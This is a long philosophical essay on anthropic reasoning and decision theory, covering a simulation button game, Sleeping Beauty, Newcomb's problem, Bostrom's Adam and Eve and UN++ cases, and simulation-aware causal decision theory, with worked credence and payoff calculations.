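Halfing and thirding disagree only about how much credence each possible world should get. Once the player supposes that she has pressed "sim", only one world remains, the one with 1,001 players. Both methods give that world a credence of 1 and divide it evenly among the players, so she has a 1/1,001 chance of being the original. Supposing "not sim" also leaves a single world, with only one person in it.

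This also lets the game avoid a known problem for thirders who follow evidential decision theory. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* gives a Sleeping Beauty example in which choosing Left pays 5 on heads and choosing Right pays 2 at each waking on tails. Before the toss, Left is worth 2.5 and Right is worth 2. But on waking, the thirder values Left at 1/3 × 5, or about 1.67, and Right at 2/3 × 2 × 2, or about 2.67. She chooses Right because she has counted the second tails waking twice, once in the probability and once in the stakes.

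The simulation game has no coin, so thirding can't shift credence from one possible world to another. A wholly selfish player wouldn't make this mistake with the coin either. She would count only the 2 she received at the present waking, value Right at about 1.33, and choose Left. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a forum post that defends combining such credences with evidential decision theory, similarly notes that the standard objections assume an agent who cares about others in the same situation.

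### If the copies don't always match

Pallas stipulates that all the players choose alike. In *Anthropic decision theory* (2011), Sleeping Beauty is only "pretty sure" that her copies will decide as she does. Even slight doubt about this can change the answer, and here it does matter whether the player is a halfer or a thirder.

Suppose originals press each button half the time. In a thousand games, 500 originals press "not sim" and 500 press "sim", which creates 500,000 copies. If all the copies press "sim" too, everyone who presses "not sim" is an original. But if 1% of the copies press "not sim" instead, those 5,000 copies outnumber the 500 originals who did so by ten to one. A thirder counts all these players equally, so if she presses "not sim", she has only a 1 in 11 chance of being an original.

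| Share of copies who depart from the original's choice | Value of "sim" | "Not sim" for a thirder | "Not sim" for a halfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.63 |

The thirder should switch to "sim" if more than about 0.7% of the copies depart. With a single copy, the threshold is about 36%. Adding copies makes "sim" look worse when the matching is perfect, but it also lowers the departure rate at which she should switch.

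In the bottom row, the copies' choices are independent of the original's. The thirder's credence that she is the original is then 1 in 501 whichever button she presses, so her choice is no evidence about who she is. "Sim" is therefore better by 0.1, as it would be for anyone whose credence in being the original didn't depend on which button they pressed.

The halfer gives half her credence to the world that contains only the original, however many players the other world contains. Even a thousand copies pressing buttons at random in the other world therefore can't outweigh that one original. If she presses "not sim", her credence in being the original is still about 2/3, so she finds "not sim" better even when the players' choices are unrelated.

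### Choosing what year it is

At the end of the post, pallas asks whether the players could "choose" which year it is if the simulation happened only a year later.

Suppose X plays in 2030 and the computer runs the copies in 2031, and the screen doesn't show the date. If a player presses "not sim", there will be no copies, so it must be 2030. If she presses "sim", there is a 1 in 1,001 chance that it is 2030, and otherwise it is 2031. The payoffs are the same as before, so "sim" is still worth about 0.20 and "not sim" 0.9.

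The absent-minded driver is in much the same position. If he exits, he can be certain that he is at the first exit, but exiting did not move him back along the road. Likewise, if X had pressed "sim" in 2030, it would still have been 2030. The player "chooses" the year only in the sense that she chooses what evidence she will have about it.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that the computer breaks down during the year before it is due to run the copies. If the agent presses "sim", there are now two possible worlds, one with 1,001 players and one with only the original, so halfing and thirding again give different answers. A halfer gives herself about a 10% chance of being a copy, so "sim" is worth 0.92 to her and she presses it. A thirder puts that chance at about 99%, so "sim" is worth only 0.21 to her and she presses "not sim". She would do so even if the computer had only a 1 in 6,000 chance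 of surviving the year, whereas a halfer would press "not sim" only if that chance were above about 1 in 8.

Some writers think that humanity faces a version of the delayed game. Greene argues in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* that if we believe our civilisation will one day run many simulations of its ancestors, we should believe we are probably in one now. The forum post *Newcomb, Bostrom, Calvin* treats humanity's decisions as evidence in the same way. We should become more confident of being in a simulation if we are heading towards making them, and less confident if we pass laws against them. A commenter on pallas's post wondered whether we should therefore commit to giving simulated ancestors a pleasant afterlife, since this would arguably make it more likely that we will have one too.

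Thomas rejects this kind of inference, although he argues on other grounds that we are probably simulated. The inference is certainly weaker for humanity than for X, who knows that any copy of her exists only because an original pressed the same button. We don't know that anyone simulating us made the same choice as us. Even if we gave up running simulations, we could still be living in one run by people who hadn't.

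## Is such evidence a reason to act?

A self-interested player in pallas's game should expect about 0.20 if she presses "sim" and 0.9 if she presses "not sim". A causal theorist can accept both figures and still tell her to press "sim".

The player is already either the original or a copy, and neither button can change that. If she is the original, "sim" pays her 1 and "not sim" pays her 0.9. If she is a copy, "sim" pays her 0.2 and "not sim" pays her 0.1. So "sim" pays 0.1 more in both positions, which decision theorists express by calling it the dominant option. The causal formula gives the same answer, where q is her credence in being a copy:

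U(sim) = (1 − q) × 1 + q × 0.2 = 1 − 0.8q

U(not sim) = (1 − q) × 0.9 + q × 0.1 = 0.9 − 0.8q

The difference is 0.1 whatever q is, so the player doesn't have to work out how likely she is to be a copy. A halfer and a thirder who both follow the causal rule will therefore press the same button.

One comment on *Simulation argument meets decision theory* offers a reply to this argument. Suppose the original thinks that survival is a matter of psychological continuity, so that a simulation is as much her future self as the woman who stays at the real computer. Then pressing "sim" causes nearly all her future selves to receive 0.2, and she could refuse on causal grounds. This reply would be more convincing if the copies started from her state after she pressed the button, but they start from her state before it. If each player cares only about the person at her own computer, the dominance argument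 still holds.

Another commenter suspected that a preference for "not sim" was a case of Simpson's paradox, in which one option does better within every group but worse overall. This is easy to check in the thousand games from before, where half the originals press "sim" and 0.1% of the copies choose differently from their original.

| | Average payoff from "sim" | Average payoff from "not sim" |
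|---|---|---|
| Originals | 1 | 0.9 |
| Copies | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| All players | 0.20 | 0.50 |

"Sim" does worse overall only because nearly everyone who presses it is a copy. In the same way, a good hospital can have a higher death rate than a bad one because it takes the most serious cases. A patient would be wrong to avoid the good hospital for that reason, since going there wouldn't make her more ill. An evidential theorist can reply that a patient usually has some idea how ill she is before she picks a hospital, and that she then learns nothing more from her choice. The player has no such clue to her position.

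### Managing the news

The causal theorist objects that someone who presses "not sim" is only managing the news. She gets good news about who she is, but she doesn't make anything better for herself.

One commenter compares the game to erasing the strongest evidence of global warming from everyone's mind. People would then be less inclined to expect a catastrophe, though it would be just as likely as before. The commenter says that "sim" lowers the player's expectations in the same way, by leaving her unsure whether she is the original, and that she should press it because nothing has actually got worse for her. The commenter adds that the problem matters for building an AI, since we don't want it to tamper with its own expectations.

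The comparison isn't quite fair to evidential theorists. Someone who is about to erase the evidence has already seen it, and he knows that erasing it won't cool the planet. Given everything he knows, a catastrophe is just as likely whether or not he erases the evidence, so an evidential theorist has no reason to erase it. By contrast, the player can add "I press 'not sim'" to what she already knows about the game, without forgetting or hiding anything, and it follows that she is the original.

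The complaint can survive without the comparison, because one can still doubt that good news is worth 0.1 when the act doesn't cause what the news is about. Defenders of "not sim" answer that the same complaint applies to Newcomb's problem, where a woman can take box B alone or both box A and box B. Box A contains $1,000. Box B contains $1,000,000 if a very reliable predictor expected her to take only B, and otherwise nothing. The predictor has already filled the boxes, so she gets $1,000 more by taking both, whatever is in B. A causal theorist therefore takes both. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, she should expect $990,000 from B alone and $11,000 from both, so an evidential theorist takes only B.

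When a commenter pointed out the resemblance, pallas agreed and said that dominance gives the wrong answer in both cases because the act "influences" the state. Someone who takes one box on evidential grounds can't reject "not sim" just because "sim" is dominant. This won't persuade anyone who takes both boxes.

Another difference between the cases makes "not sim" harder to defend. One-boxers often point out that they end up rich. In Elga's dialogue *Newcomb University*, a causal theorist called Causey explains that children, animals and freshmen keep their fingers out of certain electrical outlets, while experts in avoiding shocks put their fingers in and get shocked. The joke is that the people who reason as Causey recommends get hurt.

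It's less clear who is worse off for pressing "sim". An original who presses it leaves with 1, and an original who presses "not sim" leaves with 0.9. The copies leave with only 0.2, but they wouldn't have existed if the players had all been disposed to press "not sim". By contrast, a two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 would probably have found a million dollars if she had been disposed to take one box. An evidential egoist can answer that she is asking only what she herself should expect, not how any particular person would have fared. That answer is consistent, but she can no longer point to anyone who is worse off for having pressed "sim".

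Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, note that if declining the $1,000 caused the predictor to have put the million in the box, contrary to appearances, a causal theorist would take one box too, and the two decision rules would agree about Newcomb's problem. They argue that this possibility creates a dilemma for causal theorists. A similar argument is harder to make about the simulation game. The supposed effect in Newcomb's problem is money in a box, which is there or not regardless of who is asking, whereas the supposed effect in the game is that the player is the original, which a complete record of the world wouldn't include. Bostrom suggests that causation should be an objective notion that doesn't depend on such indexical facts. If so, nothing the player does can cause her to be the original, even if some choices do affect the past.

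A commenter who at first endorsed "sim" changed sides after imagining that the copies got a horrible punishment instead of a small reward. Suppose a copy gets −1,000 for "sim" and −1,000.1 for "not sim". "Sim" is still dominant by 0.1, but a player who presses it should expect about −999, and few people would press it calmly. The causal theorist can say that a copy will suffer whichever button she presses and may as well suffer slightly less. Some of our reluctance may also come from the thought of creating a thousand people who will suffer, which a complete egoist wouldn't mind.

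### Choosing for every copy at once

Some writers accept neither the causal rule nor the evidential rule here. They point out that the players all run the same decision procedure, whether in a computer or a brain, and suggest that each should choose as if she were setting the procedure's output for all of them. Armstrong (2011) bases his theory on "self-confirming linkings" between agents' decisions. He recommends it for the gains it makes possible and doesn't claim it is the ideal decision theory.

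On this view the player only has to pick the output with the best result, and doesn't need to ask what her choice is evidence of. If the procedure returns "sim", there will be 1,001 players who press "sim". If it returns "not sim", there will be one player, who presses "not sim".

A commenter who tried to apply this method to pallas's game raised the question "best outcome for whom?" but didn't answer it. The commenter usually worked out how likely one is to be each person, then followed the strategy that does best for whoever one probably is. That first step isn't possible here, because how likely the player is to be a copy depends on the strategy.

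Suppose the player holds fixed who she is and compares the two outputs. If she is the original, "sim" gives her 1 instead of 0.9. If she is a copy, "sim" gives her 0.2, and "not sim" means that she never exists. Unless she would rather not exist than receive 0.2, "sim" is better for her in both positions, which gives a new form of the dominance argument. Another commenter similarly said that everyone does better if the answer is "sim".

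She might instead let her position vary with the output, which gives the evidential answer again. So a self-interested player can't use the idea of a shared procedure to choose a button until she decides whether to hold her own identity fixed. She avoids the problem if she cares only about the original or about everyone's total, since she can then rank the outputs without knowing who she is.

### Reversing the copies' payoffs

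Several commenters thought that the game would be more interesting if copies did better by pressing "not sim".

| | Presses "sim" | Presses "not sim" |
|---|---|---|
| The original | 1 | 0.9 |
| Each copy | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Neither button is dominant now. A causal theorist gains 0.1 from "sim" if she is the original and loses 0.1 if she is a copy, so she should press "sim" if her credence in being a copy is below 1/2, and "not sim" if it is above 1/2.

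But her credence depends on what she expects to do. If she is inclined to press "sim", she should assume that the original was too, so there are probably a thousand copies and she is probably one of them. That gives her a reason to press "not sim". If she is inclined to press "not sim", she should think that there are no copies and that she is the original, which gives her a reason to press "sim".

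She can escape from this circle only by being undecided to the right degree. Suppose that every player presses "sim" with the same probability s, so that they share an inclination even if they end up pressing different buttons. The original then creates a thousand copies with probability s. The player's credence in being a copy is

- 1,000s / (1 + 1,000s) if she is a thirder, which equals 1/2 when s is 0.001;
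- (1,000 / 1,001) × s if she is a halfer, which equals 1/2 when s is about 0.5.

The thirder's figure comes from counting players. If 999 originals press "not sim" and one presses "sim" in a thousand games, there are a thousand originals and a thousand copies. The halfer doesn't count players this way, so she needs a world with copies to be about as likely as a world without any.

| Number of copies that "sim" creates | Balanced probability of "sim" for a thirder | Balanced probability of "sim" for a halfer |
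|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 10% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | about 50% |

So the dispute between halfers and thirders, which didn't affect the causal answer in the original game, now changes it by a factor of about 500. The balance is at least stable, because if a thirder became slightly more inclined to press "sim", her credence in being a copy would rise above 1/2, and she would have a reason to press it less. But both buttons are worth 0.55 to her at the balance, so although she would stop changing her mind there, she has no reason to press "sim" exactly one time in a thousand.

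The evidential theorist has no such trouble. "Sim" is worth about 0.10 to her and "not sim" is worth 0.9, so she presses "not sim". Her answer is also awkward, because once she is sure that she will press "not sim", she can be sure that she is the original, and she knows that the original gets 0.1 more from "sim". She doesn't change her mind because pressing "sim" would mean she had been wrong to think she was the original.

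Bostrom's Meta-Newcomb problem is another case in which a causal theorist's choice undermines itself. The boxes are as before, but the predictor may either have filled box B already or be waiting to see what the player takes. A second, equally impressive predictor tells her that either she will take both boxes and the first predictor will move afterwards, or she will take only B and the first predictor has already moved. If she expects to take both, she should take only B, because her choice will determine what is in it. If she expects to take only B, she should take both, because B's contents are already settled. She is unsure whether her choice has an effect, whereas the player in the reversed game knows what each button does but is unsure who is pressing it.

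### Adam, Eve and the gamma-ray bursts

In the simulation game, a choice is evidence about the person who makes it. In *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, Bostrom (2001) discusses cases, such as Lazy Adam and his deer, in which a choice seems to be evidence about something unrelated to the chooser. These cases all rely on Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, that people should reason as if they were a random sample from a reference class. He takes that class here to include everyone who will ever live.

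In the simplest case, a serpent uses Adam's reasoning to tell Eve that she needn't worry about getting pregnant. If she would ordinarily put the chance of pregnancy at 1/2, applying Bayes' theorem reduces it to less than one in a billion. In another case, Adam shuffles a pack of cards, and Eve later "chooses" the top card by resolving to have a child unless that card is the queen of spades.

The UN++ case is set in 2100. A world government called UN++ learns that a series of gamma-ray bursts may damage human settlements, and that each has a 90% chance of happening. It resolves that for every burst that happens, it will build enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans who will ever live. Take a single burst and a factor of 1,000. If the burst happens, it is 1,000 times less likely that a randomly chosen human would be born as early as the members of UN++. The probability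 of a burst therefore falls from 90% to

(0.9 / 1,000) / (0.9 / 1,000 + 0.1), or about 0.9%.

Bostrom denies that a policy about colonies can stop explosions in space, although it looks as though it can. He still thinks that a government that accepted the self-sampling assumption would be right to expect the explosions not to happen.

Bostrom's argument is the one he gives about Adam. To judge what would have happened if Adam had made his resolution about the deer, Bostrom uses a simplified version of David Lewis's theory. This means considering a possible world in which Adam makes the resolution, and which otherwise matches the actual world as closely as possible in its laws and in its history up to that moment. In that world the deer are where they were in the actual world, and no law connects them with anyone's plans to have children. So almost certainly no wounded deer would have come.

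Adam can't reach this conclusion himself because he doesn't know that people were born after him. If he knew, he would have to be certain that any resolution he made would fail, since those people exist only if he has a child, and after such a resolution he has a child only if no deer comes. Without that knowledge he is rational but mistaken. Bostrom doesn't think that misleading the first two humans discredits the method. If ninety of a hundred prisoners are in blue cells and ten are in red, each should be 90% confident of being in a blue cell, even though this misleads the ten in red cells.

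UN++ is harder to dismiss, because people might one day be in a position to try it. Bostrom argues that even if we can set up UN++, and doing so would give us good reason to expect no bursts, it doesn't follow that we have the power to prevent them. Setting it up would indicate that the bursts won't happen, but if we never set it up, it can still be false that there would have been no bursts if we had. He adds that anyone who accepts the self-sampling assumption should think it astronomically unlikely that we will ever be in a position to set up UN++, because then either a series of likely bursts would fail to happen or we would turn out to be among the very first of an enormous number of humans.

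Bostrom says that under non-causal theories, UN++ should adopt the plan if a burst would be bad enough. A causal theorist would call the plan misguided unless a long run of missing bursts would itself amount to a strange kind of causation. In that case, UN++ should adopt the plan if and only if it expects to. Each inclination then supports itself, which is the opposite of what happens in the reversed game.

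### Apparent causal powers

A thirder doesn't get these results, because thirding favours worlds with more people, and this exactly cancels the surprise of being born so early. In the example above, the burst gains a factor of 1,000 and then loses it, so its probability stays at 90%. *An Argument for the Non-Arbitrary Existence Hypothesis using Anthropic Reasoning* (2020) notes that thirding, which it calls SIA, is immune to the Adam and Eve cases, and it makes one of them worse for SIA's opponents. Adam and Eve know pi to two decimal places and are about to work it out to five. They resolve to have a child unless the fifth decimal is 7. By the self-sampling assumption, they should then be nearly certain that it is 7, even though it is necessarily 9.

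In *Choosing Beauty*, Friederich (2016) proposes as a general test that an approach to self-locating belief shouldn't recommend credences that are "as if anyone had anomalous causal powers". He argues that David Lewis's answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem fails this test in a new version of the case. As a simple example of how it could fail, suppose Beauty can choose on Monday which result of the coming toss leads to a second waking. If she is a halfer, learns that it is Monday, and updates in the normal way, she becomes 2/3 confident that the toss won't lead to a second waking. So she can make herself 2/3 confident of heads or of tails by choosing which result leads to it.

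Philosophers still dispute Lewis's answer. In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) considers a version of the case in which Beauty dreams. While dreaming, she has a credence of 1/2 in heads, but when the researchers wake her and she updates on being woken that day, it falls below 1/2. For instance, if she dreams on both days and gives each combination of day and coin result a credence of 1/4, waking rules out heads-and-Tuesday and lowers her credence in heads to 1/3. Ackermans also rejects a recent defence of Lewis's position by Schwarz, who suggests that the answer to a related case might depend on whether one assesses a rule for updating beliefs by evidential or causal decision theory.

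Thirders also have apparent powers to explain. The forum post *Anthropical Motte and Bailey in two versions of Sleeping Beauty* objects to the idea that we can "blackmail reality" by creating copies of our minds. Suppose a man has a lottery ticket with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning. He arranges to sleep through the draw and to have a million people wake up in his state of mind if he wins, but only one if he loses. On waking, he would be about 99.9% confident that he had won if he were a thirder, but would still put the chance at 1 in 1,000 if he were a halfer. So thirders get into trouble when they don't know which of many people they are, while halfers who follow Lewis get into trouble when they know that they came first.

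Friederich's own solution, proposed in *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology* (2017), is that one's reference class should contain exactly those observers whom one could be, given one's background information. Adam knows that he is one of the first two humans, so his billions of descendants don't belong in his reference class, and he has no reason to expect a deer. *Puzzles of Self-Locating Belief* (2021), a chapter of Friederich's book on multiverse theories, argues that this solution removes the apparent powers from the Adam and Eve cases and from a version of Sleeping Beauty.

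The player in the simulation game still has this evidence. If she presses "sim", she could be any of 1,001 people, so they all belong in her reference class, and if she presses "not sim", there is only one person she could be. Bostrom's cases therefore do little to help a causal theorist who wants to show that the player is wrong about the probabilities. The causal theorist has to argue that she is right about them but shouldn't act on them.

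### Simulating an afterlife

In the discussion of pallas's game, the commenter who hoped to gain an afterlife by giving one to simulated ancestors suspected the argument was flawed but couldn't say how.

The 2015 post *Newcomb, Bostrom, Calvin* develops a similar plan. The simulated people would live in a world like ours and, after death, move to a long but finite afterlife in the same simulation, where they could rejoin people they had lost. Building such simulations would be evidence that we were in one ourselves. The author expects the plan to appeal to people who take one box in Newcomb's problem. He compares them with Calvinists who try to act in keeping with an outcome that already seems determined.

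In a later clarification, the author gives made-up figures for how confident a person watching this happen might be that she is in a simulation: 4% when many people start raising funds, 20% when the simulations exist but nobody has turned them on, and 50% when they are running. If an evidential theorist accepted these figures and every simulation had an afterlife, turning the simulations on would be worth as much to her as a 30% chance of an afterlife, whereas a causal theorist would see no benefit to her own future.

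The post argues that two-boxers should also become more confident, because if some people here are keen to build such simulations, people one level up may have been keen too. That could make a two-boxer more hopeful, but it wouldn't give her a selfish reason to help.

One commenter gave a smaller example. A man will lose his job tomorrow unless an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance occurs. He sets up millions of simulations of himself in his current state, in all of which the event will occur, and concludes that he is almost certainly safe. The author replied that this can raise the man's credence that he will keep his job, but that whether it raises the likelihood is an open question. The man who set up the simulations still has a 999 in 1,000 chance of losing his job, because the plan only adds people who feel just like him and will keep theirs.

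The author also says that the simulated people would be new individuals, not copies of us, and would resemble us only in their general situation. A single person's donation would therefore be very slight evidence about what some other civilisation did.

Another commenter objected that if simulations with an afterlife were common, we should expect to be in the afterlife already. If a simulated person lived for 80 years and then spent 8,000 years in the afterlife, only about 1% of her time would come before death. Whether this counts against the plan again depends on the reference class. Someone who could tell that she was in the afterlife wouldn't be in our position, so on Friederich's proposal we should leave her out of the class.

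The post also suggests that the plan may be worth trying even for people who think it very unlikely to work, because the reward could be trillions of lifetimes long. But large stakes can count against the plan too. Greene argues that anyone deciding whether to create simulations has to consider the risk that our world is a simulation and that its creators will end it, and that this risk gives us a reason to doubt that creating simulations has positive expected value.

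The commenter who first raised the idea in 2014 thought the strongest objection was moral. The plan works only if the simulated people can't tell their world from ours, so their world has to contain disease, grief and everything else that is bad about ours. Someone replied that it would be cruel to recreate all this when we could leave it out, and that we should recreate it only if everyone cared about nothing but their own experience. The commenter accepted that this objection might be decisive, but pointed out that it doesn't challenge the decision theory, since going ahead could still be rational if we were completely selfish.

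*Newcomb, Bostrom, Calvin* claims that altruists could support the plan too, because the simulated people might have much better lives than any biological child. That might be true if the only alternative were never creating them. But anyone able to give them a pleasant afterlife could presumably give them a pleasant life from the start. They would suffer before death only so that the planners could think they might be simulated themselves.

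So concern for the simulated people counts against the plan, and a little concern would be enough to justify rejecting it. Suppose the avoidable suffering in one simulated life is as bad as 1 unit of the planner's own suffering, an afterlife is worth 100 units to her, and the plan raises her credence in having one by 50 percentage points. The plan is then worth 50 units to her on evidential grounds. If it involves a billion simulated people, she should reject it unless she gives their suffering less than one twenty-millionth of the weight she gives her own.

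## Is uncertainty enough when another copy receives the reward?

A causal theorist takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem because she thinks the predictor has already settled what is in box B. But the predictor may have to simulate her to predict her choice, in which case she can't be sure that she isn't the simulation. If she is, her choice will determine whether the predictor puts a million dollars in box B. That could give her a purely causal reason to take only that box.

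Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, reaches this idea by asking how the predictor could be so accurate. Some people find the choice hard, and any of their memories might affect it. Neal thinks the only plausible method is to measure the relevant aspects of the chooser's brain and simulate her thinking on a very powerful computer. If consciousness depends on how a system functions, the simulation is conscious too, and the chooser cannot know that she is not the simulation.

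Aaronson had made the same proposal in a 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. He imagines a chooser who decides by counting the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" (an annoying counsellor there) and "candy bar". The total is 27, an odd number, so she takes one box. To foresee this, the predictor would have to trace her thoughts back to summer camp. Aaronson concludes that predicting this one choice is as hard as predicting anything else about her, so a predictor that can do it must contain a copy of her. She can't prove that she is the real one by pinching herself, because the copy does that too.

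A commenter replied that the predictor only has to foresee which boxes she takes, so it might need to simulate only a small part of her brain. If Aaronson's argument became famous, the predictor could check whether she knew and accepted it. This seems right about many people, such as someone who has defended one-boxing in print for thirty years.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that the chooser should perhaps identify with the prediction even if the predictor runs no simulation, since the prediction matches her choice, as a copy's choice would. But a prediction written in a notebook has no experiences, and someone wondering which boxes to take can tell that she isn't one. The argument is more plausible if the predictor does simulate her, so let's assume that it does.

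### Who gets the million?

Suppose the predictor runs one perfect simulation, and fills box B if and only if the simulation takes only that box. The chooser is 50% confident that she is the simulation. If she is, taking only box B puts $1,000,000 in the real chooser's box. If she isn't, it costs her the $1,000 in box A. Cooper and colleagues calculate that one-boxing is therefore better on the causal rule by

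½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

The calculation doesn't require choices to affect the past. The chooser doesn't have to think her choice settles who she is either, because the predictor runs the simulation whatever she does. A commenter on the forum post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* compares her to someone who knows she is descended from a famous person but not whether she is a grandchild or great-grandchild.

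But only the real chooser gets the million. In the forum post, the simulated chooser opens the boxes, finds something like static, and ceases to exist. When Aaronson returned to the problem in *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, one reader asked what the simulated chooser would find in the box. Another asked why the predictor wouldn't just end the simulation once it had what it needed.

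If the simulated chooser gets nothing whatever she does, and each chooser cares only about what she herself receives, the advantage of one-boxing becomes

½ × $0 − ½ × $1,000 = −$500

So a causal theorist with indexical self-interest should still take both boxes. Dr Evil had a selfish reason to surrender because the Force would torture Dup himself. Newcomb's problem gives the chooser no similar reason, though the predictor could create one by offering the simulation something worth more than $1,000 to her for taking one box.

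A little concern for the real chooser would be enough. Suppose a chooser who thinks she has a ½ chance of being the simulation would, if simulated, value the real chooser's money at a fraction w of her own. She should take one box if ½ × w × 1,000,000 is greater than ½ × 1,000, or w is above 1/1,000. If she were 99% confident of being the simulation, the threshold would fall to about 1/99,000. She would always need some concern, because a simulated egoist has no reason to choose either way.

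The table shows how much better one-boxing is than two-boxing for someone who is 50% confident that she is the simulation. The evidential figures assume that the two choices match.

| What she cares about | Causal rule | Evidential rule |
|---|---|---|
| Herself, whichever chooser she is | −$500 | +$499,500 |
| The real chooser | +$499,500 | +$999,000 |
| A charity that gets all the money | +$499,500 | +$999,000 |
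| Both choosers, by sum | +$499,500 | +$999,000 |
| Both choosers, by average | +$249,750 | +$499,500 |

In the top row, the evidential egoist expects $500,000 from taking one box and $500 from taking both. When Al and his duplicate had buttons to press, an egoist would choose the same way under either rule, because neither man's choice affected what the other received. Here the real chooser's winnings depend on what the simulation did.

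The evidential egoist doesn't need the simulation argument, though. If she were certain that she was real, she would expect $1,000,000 from taking one box and $1,000 from taking both. Uncertainty about whether she is real halves both figures, so she takes one box either way. The causal theorist's choice can change when she starts to wonder whether she is the simulation, but only if she cares about the real chooser.

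### A prize the real agent can't win

*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* applies the same argument to counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor works out whether she would have paid on tails, and gives her $1,000,000 if so. Assume that the predictor does this by simulating her being asked for the money, and that it runs the simulation only on heads.

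A woman asked for $100 is then either the real agent after tails or the simulation after heads. If she is 50% confident of each and cares about the real agent's winnings as much as her own, paying is better by ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $100, or $499,950. She would still have reason to pay if she valued the real agent's money at just over one ten-thousandth of her own.

If she cares only about herself, paying is worth −$50, even under the evidential rule. An evidential egoist takes one box in Newcomb's problem because, if she is real, her choice is evidence that the box in front of her is full. In the coin case, if she is real, the coin has landed tails and there is no prize. If she is the simulation, someone else gets the prize. She therefore refuses to pay, even though she doesn't know which she is and assumes that her simulation chooses as she does.

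### Where the concern comes from

Neal acknowledges that his argument needs this concern. He recommends taking one box assuming that the simulated chooser "has sympathy" for the real one, or that she had intended all along to give the money to charity. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* also says that a simulated agent would have to pursue its real counterpart's utility instead of its own, and calls this a possible "failure point" of the theory. It adds that designers of a utility-maximising agent would probably want it to behave this way. That may be true, but a designer's reasons for building an unselfish agent don't give a selfish agent a reason to change.

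Aaronson's post doesn't mention the assumption, but he states it in the comments. A reader pointed out that in a simulated world the predictor could wait for the chooser to decide before filling the box. Aaronson answered that even in a simulation, your goal "by assumption" is to maximise the earnings of the "you" in the real world.

He could defend this with his definition of "you", which counts anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour as you. On that definition, the real chooser's million is already yours. But his argument also relies on the chooser wondering which of the two she is. If she can sensibly wonder that, an egoist can also ask which of the two will get the money.

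Neal's reply to Robert Nozick, the philosopher who first discussed the problem in print, also relies on the chooser caring about her copies. Nozick argued that a friend who could see into both boxes would certainly advise taking both, so the chooser should do that even though the friend can't speak to her. Neal answers that if she is the simulation, the friend may not be there, and that a friend who understood the situation would recommend one box. This would be good advice for the real chooser, but a simulated egoist would have no reason to follow it.

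### When the predictor makes mistakes

Halfers and thirders agree about the perfect predictor, because it always runs exactly one simulation. Cooper and colleagues also consider a predictor that is right only 75% of the time. It tosses a coin, and on heads it decides at random whether to fill box B. On tails it simulates the chooser and fills the box only if the simulation takes box B alone. One-boxing then pays $750,000 on average and two-boxing pays $251,000.

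This case has the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty problem, with one chooser on heads and two on tails. A halfer's credence in being the simulation is 1/4, and a thirder's is 1/3. At either credence, an agent who cares fully about the real chooser takes one box, because the million is so much bigger than the thousand.

They can disagree if box A contains more. Suppose it contains $400,000, so one-boxing pays $750,000 on average and two-boxing pays $650,000. The predictor's mistakes might also arise differently. Neal mentions a careless assistant who introduces errors after an accurate simulation. Suppose the predictor always runs the simulation, but a quarter of the time its assistant does the opposite of what the simulation shows. The table gives the causal advantage of one-boxing in each case, again with full concern for the real chooser.

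| Source of the mistakes | Halfer | Thirder |
|---|---|---|
| A coin decides whether to simulate her | −$50,000 | +$66,667 |
| An assistant reverses a quarter of the results | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |

The thirder takes one box in both cases, which is also the better plan on average. The halfer's choice depends on where the mistakes come from, although the average payoffs are the same.

When box A holds more money, the chooser also has to care more about the other woman. A thirder now has to value the real chooser's money at more than 80% of her own, however the mistakes arise. A halfer facing the coin has to value it at more than 120%, which means caring more about the other woman than about herself.

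### One utility function for everyone

Cooper and colleagues ask how far this approach extends beyond Newcomb's problem. They define a decision problem generally as a series of states. At each state, the agent or something whose behaviour depends on hers acts, until the problem reaches a final state. A single utility function gives each final state a value. In Newcomb's problem, the final state includes what the real chooser takes home, so a simulation also judges its actions by the real chooser's winnings. Cooper and colleagues build this into the definition without arguing for it.

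Taylor (2016) had set up a similar framework in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, also placing the utility on final states without discussing whose utility it is. In the title, a "UDT policy" is the best overall plan, and "CDT+SIA" is the causal rule combined with thirding.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora, who have robbed a bank. Each twin can cooperate by refusing to testify against the other, or defect by testifying. Theodora takes a sleeping drug that stops her forming new memories, and the police wake her twice, so she has to choose twice. If she defects even once, she incriminates Dorothea. Dorothea's utility is as follows.

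| | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Dorothea can randomise, so her choice is a probability p of cooperating. In the first version of the case, she thinks that Theodora will cooperate at each waking with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Theodora would cooperate with exactly this probability if, at each waking, she ran three simulations of Dorothea, then copied the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. There would then be six simulations and one real Dorothea, so Dorothea, using thirding, is 6/7 confident that she is one of Theodora's simulations.

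The paper describes both twins as self-interested. Yet Dorothea, who thinks she is probably a simulation running in her sister's head, decides what to do in that case by considering how long Dorothea will spend in prison. Her interest is therefore in a named individual. If she had indexical self-interest and a simulation received nothing, she would lose 2 by cooperating as the real Dorothea and gain nothing by cooperating as the simulation, so she would defect.

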